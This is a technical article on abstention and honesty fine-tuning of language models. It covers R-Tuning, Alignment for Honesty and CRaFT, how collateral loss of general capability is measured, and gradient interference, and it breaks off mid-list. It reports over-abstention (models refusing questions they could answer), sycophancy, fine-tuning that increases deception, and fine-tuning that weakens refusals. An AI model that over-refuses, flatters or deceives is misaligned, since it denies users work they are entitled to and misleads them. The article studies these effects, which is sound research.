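# Preserving general capabilities during abstention and honesty fine-tuning

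## What abstention and honesty fine-tuning changes in a model

Abstention fine-tuning further trains a language model to recognize when to decline a question, for example by replying "I don't know". Developers use it to reduce hallucination, the fluent production of false or unsupported statements. It is a form of honesty fine-tuning, which tries to make a model's statements match what the model knows or believes. This training changes the same weights that the model uses for mathematics, coding and everything else, so it can weaken those unrelated abilities even as the model gets better at admitting ignorance.

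*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large test of when models decline to answer, counts as abstention any response that refrains from answering directly. This includes outright refusals, requests for a missing detail, and responses that point out a mistake in the question.

### The stages of training

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. During pretraining, it does this repeatedly on a huge collection of text, and training adjusts its weights slightly in response to each error. Nearly all of the model's factual knowledge comes from this stage. The resulting base model continues text well but follows requests unreliably.

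Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on prompts paired with target responses, raising the probability of each token in the target. Its most common use is instruction tuning, which pairs requests with good replies.

Preference training uses comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several answers, a second model learns to score answers consistently with those rankings, and the language model then learns to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no scoring model. It makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, while limiting how far the model moves from a fixed reference copy.

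In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. The reward can come from human preferences or from a program, such as one that checks the final answer to a mathematics problem.

These stages differ greatly in size. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a fully open model family that went through all of them, starting with up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, pretraining and its extensions took about 47 days, and everything afterwards took about nine. An abstention dataset is tiny by comparison. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) used 8,000 trivia questions.

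Abstention fine-tuning applies an existing training method (supervised fine-tuning, preference training or reinforcement learning) to a starting model. The starting model is the model as it was just before this training, which is a base model in some studies and a finished chat model in others.

Ordinary post-training already changes how often a model abstains, sometimes for the worse. Kirichenko and colleagues tested successive checkpoints of Tülu 3, an open model series. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO mostly increased abstention on unanswerable questions, but sharply reduced it on questions with missing context. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers then lowered abstention. The researchers suspect that rewarding definite, correct answers leaves little room for expressing uncertainty. Two reasoning models also abstained 24% less on average than the models they were based on.

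### How an abstention dataset is made

Ordinary instruction tuning supplies an answer to every question, including questions whose answers the model never learned. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) argue in *R-Tuning* that this teaches the model to guess. Consistent with this, Yang and colleagues found that training a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on the true answers to trivia questions, about a quarter of which it was unlikely to know, lowered its accuracy on 1,000 separate, familiar questions from 100% to 87.7%. Versions that learned to decline the unknown questions stayed at 95.9% or above.

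R-Tuning builds its dataset from the starting model's own mistakes:

1. The starting model answers every question in an ordinary question-answering dataset once.
2. A program compares each answer with the true one. Matches go into a "certain" set, and all other questions into an "uncertain" set.
3. The program writes a new target for each question. In the main version the target keeps the true answer, asks whether the model is sure of it, and ends with "I am sure" or "I am unsure". In a variant called R-Tuning-R, a phrase such as "It is not known" replaces the answer to every uncertain question.
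4. Supervised fine-tuning runs on the new targets.

The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the usual one for next-token prediction:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log P(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

Here $P$ is the probability the model assigns to token $t_i$ given the tokens before it. Only the tokens in the answer and the certainty phrase count.

Four questions from Zhang and colleagues' case study illustrate the steps. The first answers below came from a conventionally fine-tuned model, but suppose the starting model gave the same answers.

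| Question | First answer | True answer | Set | Target, main version | Target, R-Tuning-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is Lion Air headquartered? | Jakarta | Jakarta | Certain | Jakarta; "I am sure" | Jakarta |
| What is the native language of Joseph Conombo? | French | French | Certain | French; "I am sure" | French |
| Where was Blaine Willenborg born? | New York | Miami | Uncertain | Miami; "I am unsure" | "It is not known" |
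| What field does Lee Alvin DuBridge work in? | Music | Physics | Uncertain | Physics; "I am unsure" | "I'm not sure" |

The third target in the last column describes what the model knows. Read literally, it is false, since plenty of people know where Willenborg was born. Strictly speaking, only R-Tuning-R trains abstention. The main version of R-Tuning trains the model to answer and then flag doubt, so it still teaches the model to say "Miami", an answer it did not know. Zhang and colleagues preferred the main version because replacing the answers discards good labels.

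A single attempt is a noisy test of knowledge, because a lucky guess can put a question in the certain set. Later studies sample several answers per question. In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) sampled ten and counted a question as known only if all ten were right. One of the methods that Yang and colleagues tried required only one right answer in ten. A higher threshold marks more questions as unknown, so the dataset contains more refusals.

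The same labels also work for preference training. For each known question, Cheng and colleagues paired a correct answer with "I don't know" and marked the correct answer as preferred. For unknown questions, they marked "I don't know" as preferred over the model's wrong answer.

### Questions without an answer and questions beyond one model

Some questions can't be answered by anyone, unlike the one about Willenborg's birthplace, which has an answer that the model lacks. Two common reasons are false premises and missing information. One of the datasets that Zhang and colleagues used for testing includes a question about the lifespan of the "Leogoteo", a creature that does not exist. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't state the dog's weight. Questions with missing information are easy to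 create. The same researchers made some by deleting the context before the final question in mathematics and science problems.

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, makes the same distinction between reasons to abstain that lie in the query and limits of the model's knowledge. It adds a third reason, human values, which covers refusals of harmful requests and belongs mostly to safety training.

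The two kinds call for different responses. A good reply to the dog owner asks for the weight, whereas with Willenborg there is nothing to clarify. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning method that rewards a model both for abstaining and for correctly naming what is missing. The kinds may also differ inside the network. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an internal direction for each of the survey's three grounds. A direction is a pattern of activity that researchers can strengthen or weaken to control abstention. The experiments covered only two small models, with three and four billion parameters.

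Training a model to abstain on questions it gets wrong may also lead it to abstain on questions that are unanswerable. R-Tuning labels training questions by whether the model gets them wrong, and its models refused between 87% and 99% of questions with false premises or no known answer. These results do not establish transfer, because the test sets contained only unanswerable questions, and a model that had simply learned to refuse would also score well. Wen and colleagues report that researchers disagree on whether abstention generalises across subjects.

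Dataset builders can use the same label for every model on a question about the Leogoteo, because no model can answer it. A label for a question like the Willenborg one holds only for the model that produced it, since another model with different pretraining data may well be able to answer "Miami". Cheng and colleagues found that larger Llama 2 models received fewer "I don't know" labels on the same questions.

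They also tested training on labels from a different model. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, trained on its own labels, refused 19.2% of all test questions despite knowing the answer. This rose to 27.7% with labels from a Mistral model and 36.4% with labels from a Baichuan model, while correct answers fell from 28.6% of the test to 18.4% and 8.9%, respectively. Part of this damage arose because the borrowed datasets also contained many "I don't know" targets, and the experiment does not separate this effect from that of the mismatch. There is still good reason to expect mismatched labels to cause harm, because if the targets do not track what the model knows, it can only learn which questions look hard or learn to refuse more often overall.

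Labelling questions by whether the starting model can answer them remains standard. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) defines known questions as those the starting model answers correctly, and unknown questions as the rest. These labels can therefore become inaccurate when a developer updates the starting model.

### Sycophancy and stated confidence

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. Suppose a model correctly answers that Lion Air is based in Jakarta, the user objects that it is Singapore, and the model changes its answer. Training against sycophancy would set "Jakarta" as the target despite the objection. Because the model already has the knowledge and should keep answering, this training pushes in nearly the opposite direction from abstention training. Too much of it can make the model stick to its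 answer when the user is right.

Training for stated confidence teaches a model to attach a degree of certainty to its answers. Yang and colleagues put a phrase such as "I'm about 90% confident" before the answers to known questions, and based the number on how often the model had answered correctly in repeated attempts. Unknown questions still received a refusal. Confidence training can also leave the wording of answers unchanged. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) produces the confidence score with a separate output layer and LoRA, a small set of added weights that leaves the original ones fixed. The stated purpose of this design was to protect the model's original capabilities.

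All three kinds of training can disturb unrelated tasks because the loss measures only how well the model fits the training targets. If an update makes "I am unsure" more probable after a hard trivia question but also makes the model worse at some coding tasks, the loss does not reflect the damage to coding.

Fine-tuning can also make a model less honest. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports that mixing 1% of misaligned samples into the ordinary fine-tuning data of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lowered its honesty score, which covered sycophancy and several kinds of deception, by 25%. General capabilities showed no systematic decline, so spillover into one area does not imply spillover into all of them. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) describes a related pattern in which models fine-tuned for a specialist domain stopped saying when they didn't know something, although their internal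 ability to recognize what they knew stayed intact.

### Over-abstention and collateral degradation

Abstention training can go wrong in two ways that are easy to confuse.

Over-abstention means abstaining on a question the model could have answered correctly. For example, a model answers before fine-tuning that Lion Air is headquartered in Jakarta, but afterwards it answers "I don't know." The fact may well still be in the weights, even though the model no longer outputs it.

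Collateral degradation is a loss of general capabilities, meaning performance on tasks that the abstention data does not target. Suppose a user asks for a function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list. The starting model writes one that works. After abstention training, the model attempts the task just as readily, but its function fails when the largest number occurs twice.

R-Tuning's published figures allow a rough estimate of the first problem. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA base model answered 41.5% of the questions in one factual test correctly. After R-Tuning-R, the model attempted only 44.0% of the questions. The base model had answered 78.5% of those correctly, or 34.5% of the whole test. The trained model therefore refused the other 7.0% of the test that the base model had answered correctly. Some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses that a cautious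 model ought to decline to make.

Yang and colleagues separate over-conservativeness from forgetting by comparing each answer before and after training. Their over-conservativeness score counts changes from correct to "I don't know" but excludes changes from correct to wrong, which they attribute to forgetting rather than a failure of honesty. Their comparison covers only factual questions, so it detects forgetting close to the training data but would miss the broken function.

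The usual term for such losses, "alignment tax", does not make this distinction. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, applies it to the lower scores on public language tests that followed preference training of InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. Cheng and colleagues apply it to the correct answers that their model lost after learning to refuse, a loss that is largely over-abstention.

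A plain accuracy score also fails to separate refusal from lost ability, because it counts refusals and wrong answers alike as misses. *DeclineCraft* (2026), which tests models that answer with the help of retrieved documents, includes two models trained with a method called Trust-Align. They had learned to abstain whenever the documents did not state the answer, but the test also accepted answers from the model's own knowledge. The smaller model's answer accuracy fell from 49.1% to 22.7%, though much of the fall may be refusal, since it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. A coding score likewise drops when a model declines programming tasks it could have done, and only the responses show whether it refused or failed.

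## How the loss of general capability is measured

To find out whether abstention fine-tuning has damaged a model, researchers run the same benchmarks before and after the training. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the loss as a formula. Let $c_k(\pi)$ be the score of model $\pi$ on benchmark $k$, from 0 to 1, where none of the $K$ benchmarks covers what the new training targets. Then

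$$C(\pi)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}c_k(\pi),\qquad F=C(\pi_{\text{ref}})-C(\pi_\theta)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\pi_\theta$ the trained one. A positive $F$ means that the average score fell.

An average can hide damage, since a model that gains five points in mathematics and loses five in coding has an $F$ of zero. Gains and losses also offset each other within a single benchmark. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (Zhang, 2026) gives an example from a small model that answers questions about images. One kind of abstention training lowered its accuracy on 5,626 answerable questions by only 0.37 points, but 62 answers changed from right to wrong or to a needless abstention, and 41 became right. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) argues for counting these changes question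 by question, because learning one fact does not make up for forgetting another.

### Fixing the prompt and adding a control

The tests before and after training need the same prompt. Yang and colleagues tested their starting model, a Llama 2 chat model from 2023, on trivia questions. It scored 73.7% when given only the question, but the same model scored 64.7% when an added instruction allowed it to decline. Their simplest abstention-trained version scored 71.3% with that instruction, which is 2.4 points below the first score and 6.6 points above the second. Comparing the two scores obtained with the instruction isolates the effect of training. Comparing the trained model's score with the 73.7% shows what a user would notice if the developer introduced the training and the instruction together. *DeclineCraft* also changes the prompt template when it compares Abstain-R1 with the corresponding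 starting model.

The prompt also explains most of the small loss described earlier on 1,000 familiar questions, where Yang and colleagues' abstention-trained versions scored 95.9% or more. The untrained model's score fell from 100% to 96.8% when the prompt allowed it to decline.

Even with a fixed prompt, a before-and-after comparison does not show what caused a loss, because any further training can reduce a model's general capabilities. The comparison also needs a control, a second copy of the starting model that gets the same amount of fine-tuning on ordinary answers. Suppose the starting model scores 70%, the control 67% and the abstention-trained model 64%. Three of the six lost points would then come from fine-tuning in general, and the other three from the abstention data.

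The control may not stay at 70%. Harmon and colleagues compared almost 30 models with their earlier checkpoints and found that ordinary instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, with the largest losses on questions about culture and general knowledge, but improved performance in mathematics.

A control is useful for the honesty results too. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) describes training Qwen3 models on several datasets designed to induce honesty and, as a control, on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The models trained on Alpaca also scored high on honesty, so some of the apparent benefit of honesty data may come from ordinary chat training.

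The measured loss depends on the choice of control data. Yang and colleagues trained a control on the same questions, with true answers in place of refusals. It scored 71.5% on trivia, almost the same as the 71.3% of the simplest abstention version. However, the control's training data included facts the model didn't know, which encourages guessing. A control trained only on answers the starting model already gives would be a harder standard to meet.

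### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and gets the other 300 wrong. After abstention training, it gets 640 right and 270 wrong, and abstains on 90. Its score on all 1,000 questions has fallen from 70% to 64%, but its accuracy on attempted answers is 640/910, or 70.3%, so by that measure there is no loss.

Neither figure shows whether the model has lost any ability. Two very different models fit these totals:

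| | Right before, still right | Right before, now wrong | Right before, now abstains | Wrong before, still wrong | Wrong before, now abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 640 | 0 | 60 | 270 | 30 |
| Damaged model | 640 | 60 | 0 | 210 | 90 |

The cautious model gives the same answers as before, except for 90 that it withholds, most of which were right. The damaged model abstains on 90 questions, all of which it used to get wrong, but it now fails 60 questions that it used to answer correctly. If it had abstained on the same questions without being damaged, it would have scored 700/910, or 76.9%, on attempted answers. As *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) notes in an experiment on school mathematics, accuracy on attempted answers can rise just because a model abstains on the hard problems.

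Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, give a formula that separates the two cases. Let $c$ be the share of questions attempted, $r$ the error rate on those, and $r_0$ the error rate before abstention training. Then

$$r=\frac{r_0}{c}-G_{\text{ans}}-\frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

$G_{\text{ans}}$ is the number of answers that changed from wrong to right minus the number that changed from right to wrong, divided by the number of questions attempted. $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of abstentions on questions the model used to get wrong. In the example, $c$ is 0.91 and $r_0$ is 0.30. The cautious model has a $G_{\text{ans}}$ of zero and a $G_{\text{dis}}$ of 33%, while the damaged model has a $G_{\text{ans}}$ of −6.6% and a $G_{\text{dis}}$ of 100%, yet both have an $r$ of 29.7%.

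On real models, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that TruthRL, a reinforcement learning method for abstention, had a positive $G_{\text{ans}}$ in all nine combinations of model and dataset, with an average of 5.1%. Abstention training can therefore improve a model's answers to the kind of question it trains on. All the datasets were factual question answering, so these results don't cover coding or mathematics.

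The formula requires a record of each answer before and after training. Another test is to rerun the benchmark with an instruction to answer every question. The cautious model should return to about 700 right answers, while the damaged one should stay near 640. The starting model also needs a rerun with the same instruction, in case the new wording changes its score too.

If the 90 withheld questions are rerun on a four-option test, blind guessing would produce about 22 right answers. The model may also continue to refuse. If it answers wrongly, it may still have the knowledge, but in a form that is hard to extract. Harmon and colleagues saw this in models trained further on code, which sometimes followed the answer to a simple factual question with a block of code, so the scoring program could not easily find the answer.

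Even so, the rerun removes one known source of error. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that adding an "Unknown" option to a question can make models abstain on problems they can solve. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes close to the ideal design. Its models adjust how often they abstain based on a stated risk threshold. At a threshold of zero, they answered every question, and their accuracy matched that of a control trained with an ordinary correctness reward.

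### Telling a loss from noise

A benchmark score is an estimate from a limited number of questions. The standard error is the typical size of its random error. For a score of 70% on 1,000 questions it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3}{1000}}\approx 1.4\text{ points}$$

The standard error of the difference between two independent runs is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 2 points. About one comparison in twenty would therefore show a gap of more than 4 points even if the models were equally good. The six-point fall in the example is probably real, but a two-point fall could easily be chance.

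A paired comparison extracts more from the same test. Both models answer the same questions, and the analysis looks at the questions on which their results differ. If $b$ questions go from right to wrong and $g$ from wrong to right, out of $n$, the standard error of the change is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+g-\frac{(b-g)^2}{n}}$$

How strongly a fall in score suggests lost capability depends on how many individual answers changed. On a test of 1,000 questions, a model's score falls from 70% to 68% if 30 answers go from right to wrong and 10 go from wrong to right. The standard error of that difference is 0.6 points, so the fall is hard to attribute to chance. If 130 answers get worse and 110 improve, the standard error is 1.5 points, and the same fall is weak evidence. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting these paired differences and sampling several answers to each question.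 *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, where a score of 50% has a standard error of about 4 points. Pairing and averaging over repeated answers reduce the error of a comparison to 1 or 2 points.

Lucky guesses can change which answers are correct, even without training. A model that knows 600 answers on a four-option test of 1,000 questions and guesses the other 400 would score about 70%. If it guesses again in a second run, about 75 answers will go from right to wrong and about 75 from wrong to right. Harmon and colleagues subtract an estimate of these changes, calculated from the accuracies of the two runs and the number of options. In this example, their formula would subtract only 30 in each direction, so it probably corrects too little.

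Standard errors are often too small because they treat related results as independent, such as several questions about one passage or several answers to one question. *evalci* (2026) cites work in which accounting for these clusters made the standard error more than three times as large. Two evaluations of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two different models.

None of these calculations covers variation between training runs. Two runs on the same data can produce different models because they use different random seeds, which set the order of the examples and other random choices. In *Honesty Is a Race*, the model stopped answering altogether in two runs with a heavy penalty for wrong answers, somewhere between steps 40 and 50 in one and between steps 40 and 80 in the other. Researchers who train only one model per method can't tell whether a result comes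 from the method or from chance. Repeating the training with several seeds, for the control as well, takes a lot of compute but gives a direct estimate of this variation.

A model may have lost capability even when a test finds "no significant drop." If a model scores one point lower on 1,000 questions in an unpaired test, the 95% interval runs from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 3, so the data are compatible with serious damage. To support a claim of no meaningful loss, researchers should set the largest acceptable loss in advance, say one point, and then check that the interval excludes any larger loss. An unpaired test at 70% accuracy would need about 16,000 questions just to get a margin of error of one point. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such equivalence tests, along with a null test that compares two samples from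 the same model; if the procedure reports a difference between them, it is unreliable.

### Alignment for Honesty

Yang and colleagues' *Alignment for Honesty* introduced metrics that compare each question before and after training. They sort every response into right, wrong or declined. Write $n_{RD}$ for the number of questions that the model got right before and declines afterwards, $n_{WW}$ for those it got wrong both times, and so on. The prudence score is the share of declined questions among those that the model did not get right before and still does not get right:

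$$S_{\text{prudence}}=\frac{n_{WD}+n_{DD}}{n_{WW}+n_{DW}+n_{WD}+n_{DD}}$$

The over-conservativeness score is the share of formerly right answers that turned into refusals:

$$S_{\text{over}}=\frac{n_{RD}}{n_{RR}+n_{RW}+n_{RD}}$$

The honesty score is the average of $S_{\text{prudence}}$ and $1-S_{\text{over}}$. A model that never declines gets 50%.

In the worked example, these scores rank the wrong model higher. The cautious model has a prudence of 10%, an over-conservativeness of 8.6% and an honesty score of 50.7%, while the damaged model has 30%, 0% and 65%. The damaged model's 60 newly wrong answers don't lower its honesty score, because the scores exclude forgetting. Yang and colleagues report accuracy next to the honesty score to catch such losses, but in this example both models have an accuracy of 64%. Only the count of answers that went from right to wrong, $n_{RW}$, distinguishes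 the models.

Their training set had roughly equal numbers of questions that the starting model got right and wrong. They sampled ten answers to each question and made four kinds of training data. Absolute pairs a question with a correct answer if at least one of the ten was correct, and with a refusal otherwise. Confidence-Num adds a confidence percentage to the correct answers, and Confidence-Verb adds a phrase such as "I'm fairly confident that". Multisample uses all ten answers but replaces each wrong one with a refusal, so a question with nine correct answers appears nine times with an answer and once with a refusal.

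The results on 9,960 trivia questions were as follows, in per cent:

| Version | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Honesty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, bare question | 0 | 0 | 50.0 | 73.7 |
| Starting model, allowed to decline | 33.8 | 12.5 | 60.6 | 64.7 |
| Control, true answers | 0 | 0 | 50.0 | 71.5 |
| Absolute | 47.7 | 9.9 | 68.9 | 71.3 |
| Confidence-Num | 61.1 | 12.4 | 74.4 | 69.8 |
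| Confidence-Verb | 58.9 | 10.7 | 74.1 | 73.3 |
| Multisample | 67.7 | 15.9 | 75.9 | 68.9 |

Multisample has the highest honesty score and, of the trained versions, the lowest accuracy. It refuses questions that the model answered correctly before training, and these make up about 12% of the test. That is more than the 4.8-point fall in accuracy, so over-abstention could explain the whole fall. Confidence-Verb loses almost no accuracy on this model, but the effect varies with the starting model. With the same method, Baichuan2-Chat-7B lost 7.6 points and Qwen-Chat-7B gained 5.2.

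On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of about 14,000 questions across academic and professional subjects, accuracy rose from 47.2% to 49.9% with both Confidence-Verb and Multisample. The control's accuracy also rose, to 49.3%, so most of the gain seems to come from fine-tuning in general. The models almost never declined these questions. When the researchers added 284 MMLU questions to the training data, Multisample refused 44.6% of the questions that the starting model had answered correctly, and its accuracy fell to 33.7%. Without the refusal rate, a reader could mistake this drop for a loss of knowledge.

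The test that came closest to measuring general capabilities used 1,320 requests for summaries, code, creative writing, advice and similar work. GPT-4 and a smaller model, Auto-J, rated the responses from 1 to 10. GPT-4's average rating was 8.62 for the starting model, 8.61 for Confidence-Verb and 8.56 for Multisample. Auto-J's average was 0.02 lower for Confidence-Verb than for the starting model, and 0.04 lower for Multisample. Yang and colleagues conclude that the loss of helpfulness is insignificant.

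The results by type of request are less reassuring. GPT-4's average rating for code fell from 6.11 to 5.70 with Confidence-Verb and 5.69 with Multisample. Auto-J's average fell much less with Confidence-Verb and rose slightly with Multisample. It is hard to say whether the loss is real with only 120 code requests and no published error bars. Running the code against tests would have been more informative than asking a model to rate it. The comparison also leaves out the control, so even if the loss is real, any fine-tuning on short trivia answers might have caused it.

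### The size of reported losses

In the few studies that test beyond the abstention data, most reported losses lie between zero and five points. The best-controlled figures come from Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four models from 2024 on mathematics with reinforcement learning, then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones. Because both versions had the same amount of training, the difference reflects the unanswerable problems. The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, on five sets of answerable problems:

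| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | −2 | −5 | 0 | −4 |
| MATH-500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| OlympiadBench | −2 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Minerva (undergraduate level) | −2 | −4 | 0 | +2 |
| AMC 2023 (competition) | −8 | −7 | −10 | −3 |

The average loss per model ranges from 2.0 to 3.6 points. The competition results look worst but rest on only 40 problems. Shi and colleagues averaged eight runs, which reduces the noise from sampling answers but can't make up for so few questions. Still, only one of the twenty changes is a gain, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. It remains unclear how much of the loss is lost ability and how much is over-abstention. The tests also cover the same subject as the unanswerable training problems.

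*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) covers a wider range of skills. It reports that honesty fine-tuning of Qwen3-14B left scores on MMLU, GSM8K and IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, close to those of the starting model. The researchers picked the most honest checkpoint among those that kept at least 95% of the starting model's performance. This rule excluded checkpoints with larger losses, so the result shows that a good compromise between honesty and capability is possible, but not how much capability the training removes by default. *Abstain-R1* selected its supervised checkpoint by performance on an abstention test, which does not guard against a loss of general capability.

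Losses are often larger on answerable questions that resemble the abstention data. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) compares two 80,000-item training sets, one of which contained about 23,000 unanswerable items with refusals as targets. The 14-billion-parameter model trained on refusals scored 15.9 points lower on answerable questions when the prompt invited abstention, and its mathematics average was also lower. The other set is not a neutral control, because it used comparisons designed to improve the model's judgement of its own knowledge. Abstention training does not always cause losses. *KARL* (2026) reports that R-Tuning and two other methods significantly reduced factual accuracy, while its own method raised accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, by 4.0% for Llama 3.1 and 3.3% for Qwen2.5.

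### Abilities that studies seldom test

Most of these tests have short answers that a program can check. Long-form writing is harder to score, and Yang and colleagues are among the few who have tried, using judge models to rate it. A model could become vaguer, or fill a report with disclaimers, without any change in its GSM8K score.

Tool use and multi-step agent work get even less attention. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) studies agents that search for information. Supervised training on refusal examples left their refusal rate at around 10–13%, while one run of reinforcement learning with unanswerable questions in the data raised it to 52.2%. But this training targets search itself, so the experiment does not measure whether an abstention-trained model gets worse at other agent tasks, such as repairing a software project.

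Small losses could matter more in multi-step tasks because errors accumulate. If a task takes 20 steps and each succeeds independently 99% of the time, the whole task succeeds 82% of the time. At 98% per step, that falls to 67%. A one-point loss per step, probably too small to detect with a 1,000-question benchmark, becomes a 15-point loss on the task. Real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, which reduces the effect, but an agent that needlessly gives up at one step may abandon the whole task.

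## Why abstention training affects unrelated tasks

Abstention training can harm an unrelated task through the direction of its weight updates, or through something the abstention data teaches by accident.

### Interference between gradients

The gradient of a loss is the list of its slopes, one for each weight. Training moves the weights a small distance against the gradient, because that lowers the loss. Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the abstention loss, $g_g$ the gradient of the loss on a general task such as coding, and $\eta$ the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. A step on the abstention loss changes the weights by $-\eta g_a$, so the general loss changes by about

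$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_g\approx-\eta\,(g_a\cdot g_g)$$

The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds the results. Abstention training lowers the general task's loss if the dot product is positive and raises it if the dot product is negative.

For example, a model with only two weights might have an abstention gradient $g_a=(1,\ 0.5)$, a general-task gradient $g_g=(-0.6,\ 0.8)$ and a learning rate $\eta=0.1$. The dot product of the gradients is $1\times(-0.6)+0.5\times0.8=-0.2$, so one step of abstention training raises the general loss by about 0.02 and lowers the abstention loss by about 0.125. The conflict is in the first weight, which abstention training lowers even though raising it would reduce the general loss.

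This formula holds only for small steps because it ignores the curvature of the loss. Suppose the general loss has a curvature of 1 in every direction. Ten steps in the same direction would then add 0.2 through the dot product and another 0.625 through curvature. A long run can therefore damage performance on a general task even when the two gradients are perpendicular. Earlier training has already made a finished model's general loss low, so most large movements increase it.

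Research on safety training offers some evidence on both gradient conflict and general drift in the weights. *NeuronGuard* (2026) reports that the gradients of a user's task and of a safety loss conflict, with a negative dot product, in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) studies how ordinary fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals of harmful requests. Training on the 100 examples that conflicted least with safety weakened refusals less than training on 100 random ones, but attacks still succeeded more than 52% of the time. General drift was therefore enough to cause the damage, and conflict made it worse.

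One way to test for gradient conflict is to remove the part of $g_a$ that opposes $g_g$ before each step. In the example, this changes $g_a$ to $(0.88,\ 0.66)$, which is perpendicular to $g_g$, and the abstention loss still falls by 0.121. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) uses such a projection to protect reasoning during safety training. It proves that the projection removes the harm predicted by the dot product, but not the harm from curvature. If a model's coding still got worse under this projection, gradient conflict would not be the main cause.

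No abstention study seems to have run this test with coding or mathematics as the protected task. *GRAIT* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) has the closest measurement. It compared the average gradients for answering and for abstaining on MMLU questions. In Llama 2 7B Chat, the dot product of the two gradients was 0.008, compared with 0.103 for the answering gradient with itself. The two directions were close to perpendicular, but both came from multiple-choice questions, so the result may not carry over to code.

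Loss also predicts test scores imperfectly. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) measures general ability with a substitute loss because benchmark scores often have no usable gradient. A small rise in that loss may leave every benchmark answer unchanged.

Interference does not have to be harmful. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on questions with missing premises slightly improved performance on Omni-Math, a set of hard mathematics problems. The share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 86.44% to 86.89% for a Qwen3 model and from 76.67% to 77.78% for a DeepSeek model. This measure could miss a fall in reliability, since a model that solves a problem once in eight attempts gets the same credit as one that solves it every time.

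### Conflicting and outdated labels

If a model knows where Lion Air is headquartered but not where a smaller airline is, an abstention dataset will give two almost identical questions opposite targets, "Jakarta" and "I don't know". An update that makes "I don't know" more likely for one question will probably make it more likely for the other. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, call this static conflict.

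They measured conflict by comparing the model's internal representations of the questions. A question with a refusal target counted as conflicting if its cosine similarity to any question with an answer target exceeded 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. Labels based only on correctness produced many such pairs. Their explanation is that a tiny change in the representation can flip the most likely answer from right to wrong, while the model's certainty changes more smoothly.

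Labels can also become outdated during training, a problem Zhu and colleagues call dynamic conflict. Fine-tuning can make a model better at recalling a fact while the dataset still gives "I don't know" as the target. To look for such changes, they briefly trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on 1,000 MMLU questions that it already answered with near certainty. The probability it gave the right option rose on 69% of the 5,175 questions where that probability had been below 0.5.

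That figure overstates how many labels became outdated, because it counts any rise, however small. According to Zhu and colleagues' published counts, only about 13% of the questions that started at 0.5 or above rose. Some of the change may therefore be the model's probabilities moving towards the middle. On TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions, the same kind of training raised the score on 12% to 23% of the low-scoring questions.

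### CRaFT

Zhu and colleagues' method, CRaFT, tries to remove both kinds of conflict before abstention training begins:

1. The starting model answers every question. For multiple-choice questions, correctness is the probability of the right option, and certainty is high when one option has most of the probability. For open-ended questions, correctness is the share of ten sampled answers that match the true one, and certainty is how similar the ten answers are to each other.
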